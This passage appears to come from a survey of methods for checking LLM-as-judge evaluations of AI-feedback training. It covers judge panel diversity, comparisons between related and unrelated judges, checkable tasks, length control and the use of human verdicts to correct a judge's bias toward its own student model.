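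Adding less similar judges can improve a panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the panel's effective size on RewardBench doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3% on RewardBench, so greater independence isn't always worth the loss of accuracy. Using a different type of judge may not ensure independence, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two specialized decision models were correlated with those of ordinary language models.

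An easier check is to have a related and an unrelated model judge the same answers and report both results. If the policy trained on AI labels leads by 12 points with the related judge and 4 with the unrelated one, 8 points depend on the choice of judge. The remaining 4 could come from preferences that both judges share.

Scores on tasks with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's taste. Once someone has written the tests, a program can check whether a math answer is correct or a reply has the requested number of paragraphs, at almost no cost per answer. But no program can check whether a refusal is tactful or a summary has kept what matters. Checkable tasks are therefore a good way to verify claims about reasoning and instruction-following, but they provide little evidence about most of the helpfulness and harmlessness gains attributed to AI feedback.

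Length control takes little extra work because it reuses verdicts that the researchers already have, but it can remove some real differences in quality and leaves other stylistic preferences in place. Rewriting answers in a neutral style addresses more of these preferences, but about half of the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini remained afterward, and the rewriting model may add its own style.

A small set of human verdicts can also help correct a model judge. Li and colleagues tested this on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its student than wrongly favored the other model. Using held-out examples to adjust GPT-4's scores reduced that difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Instructing GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help.
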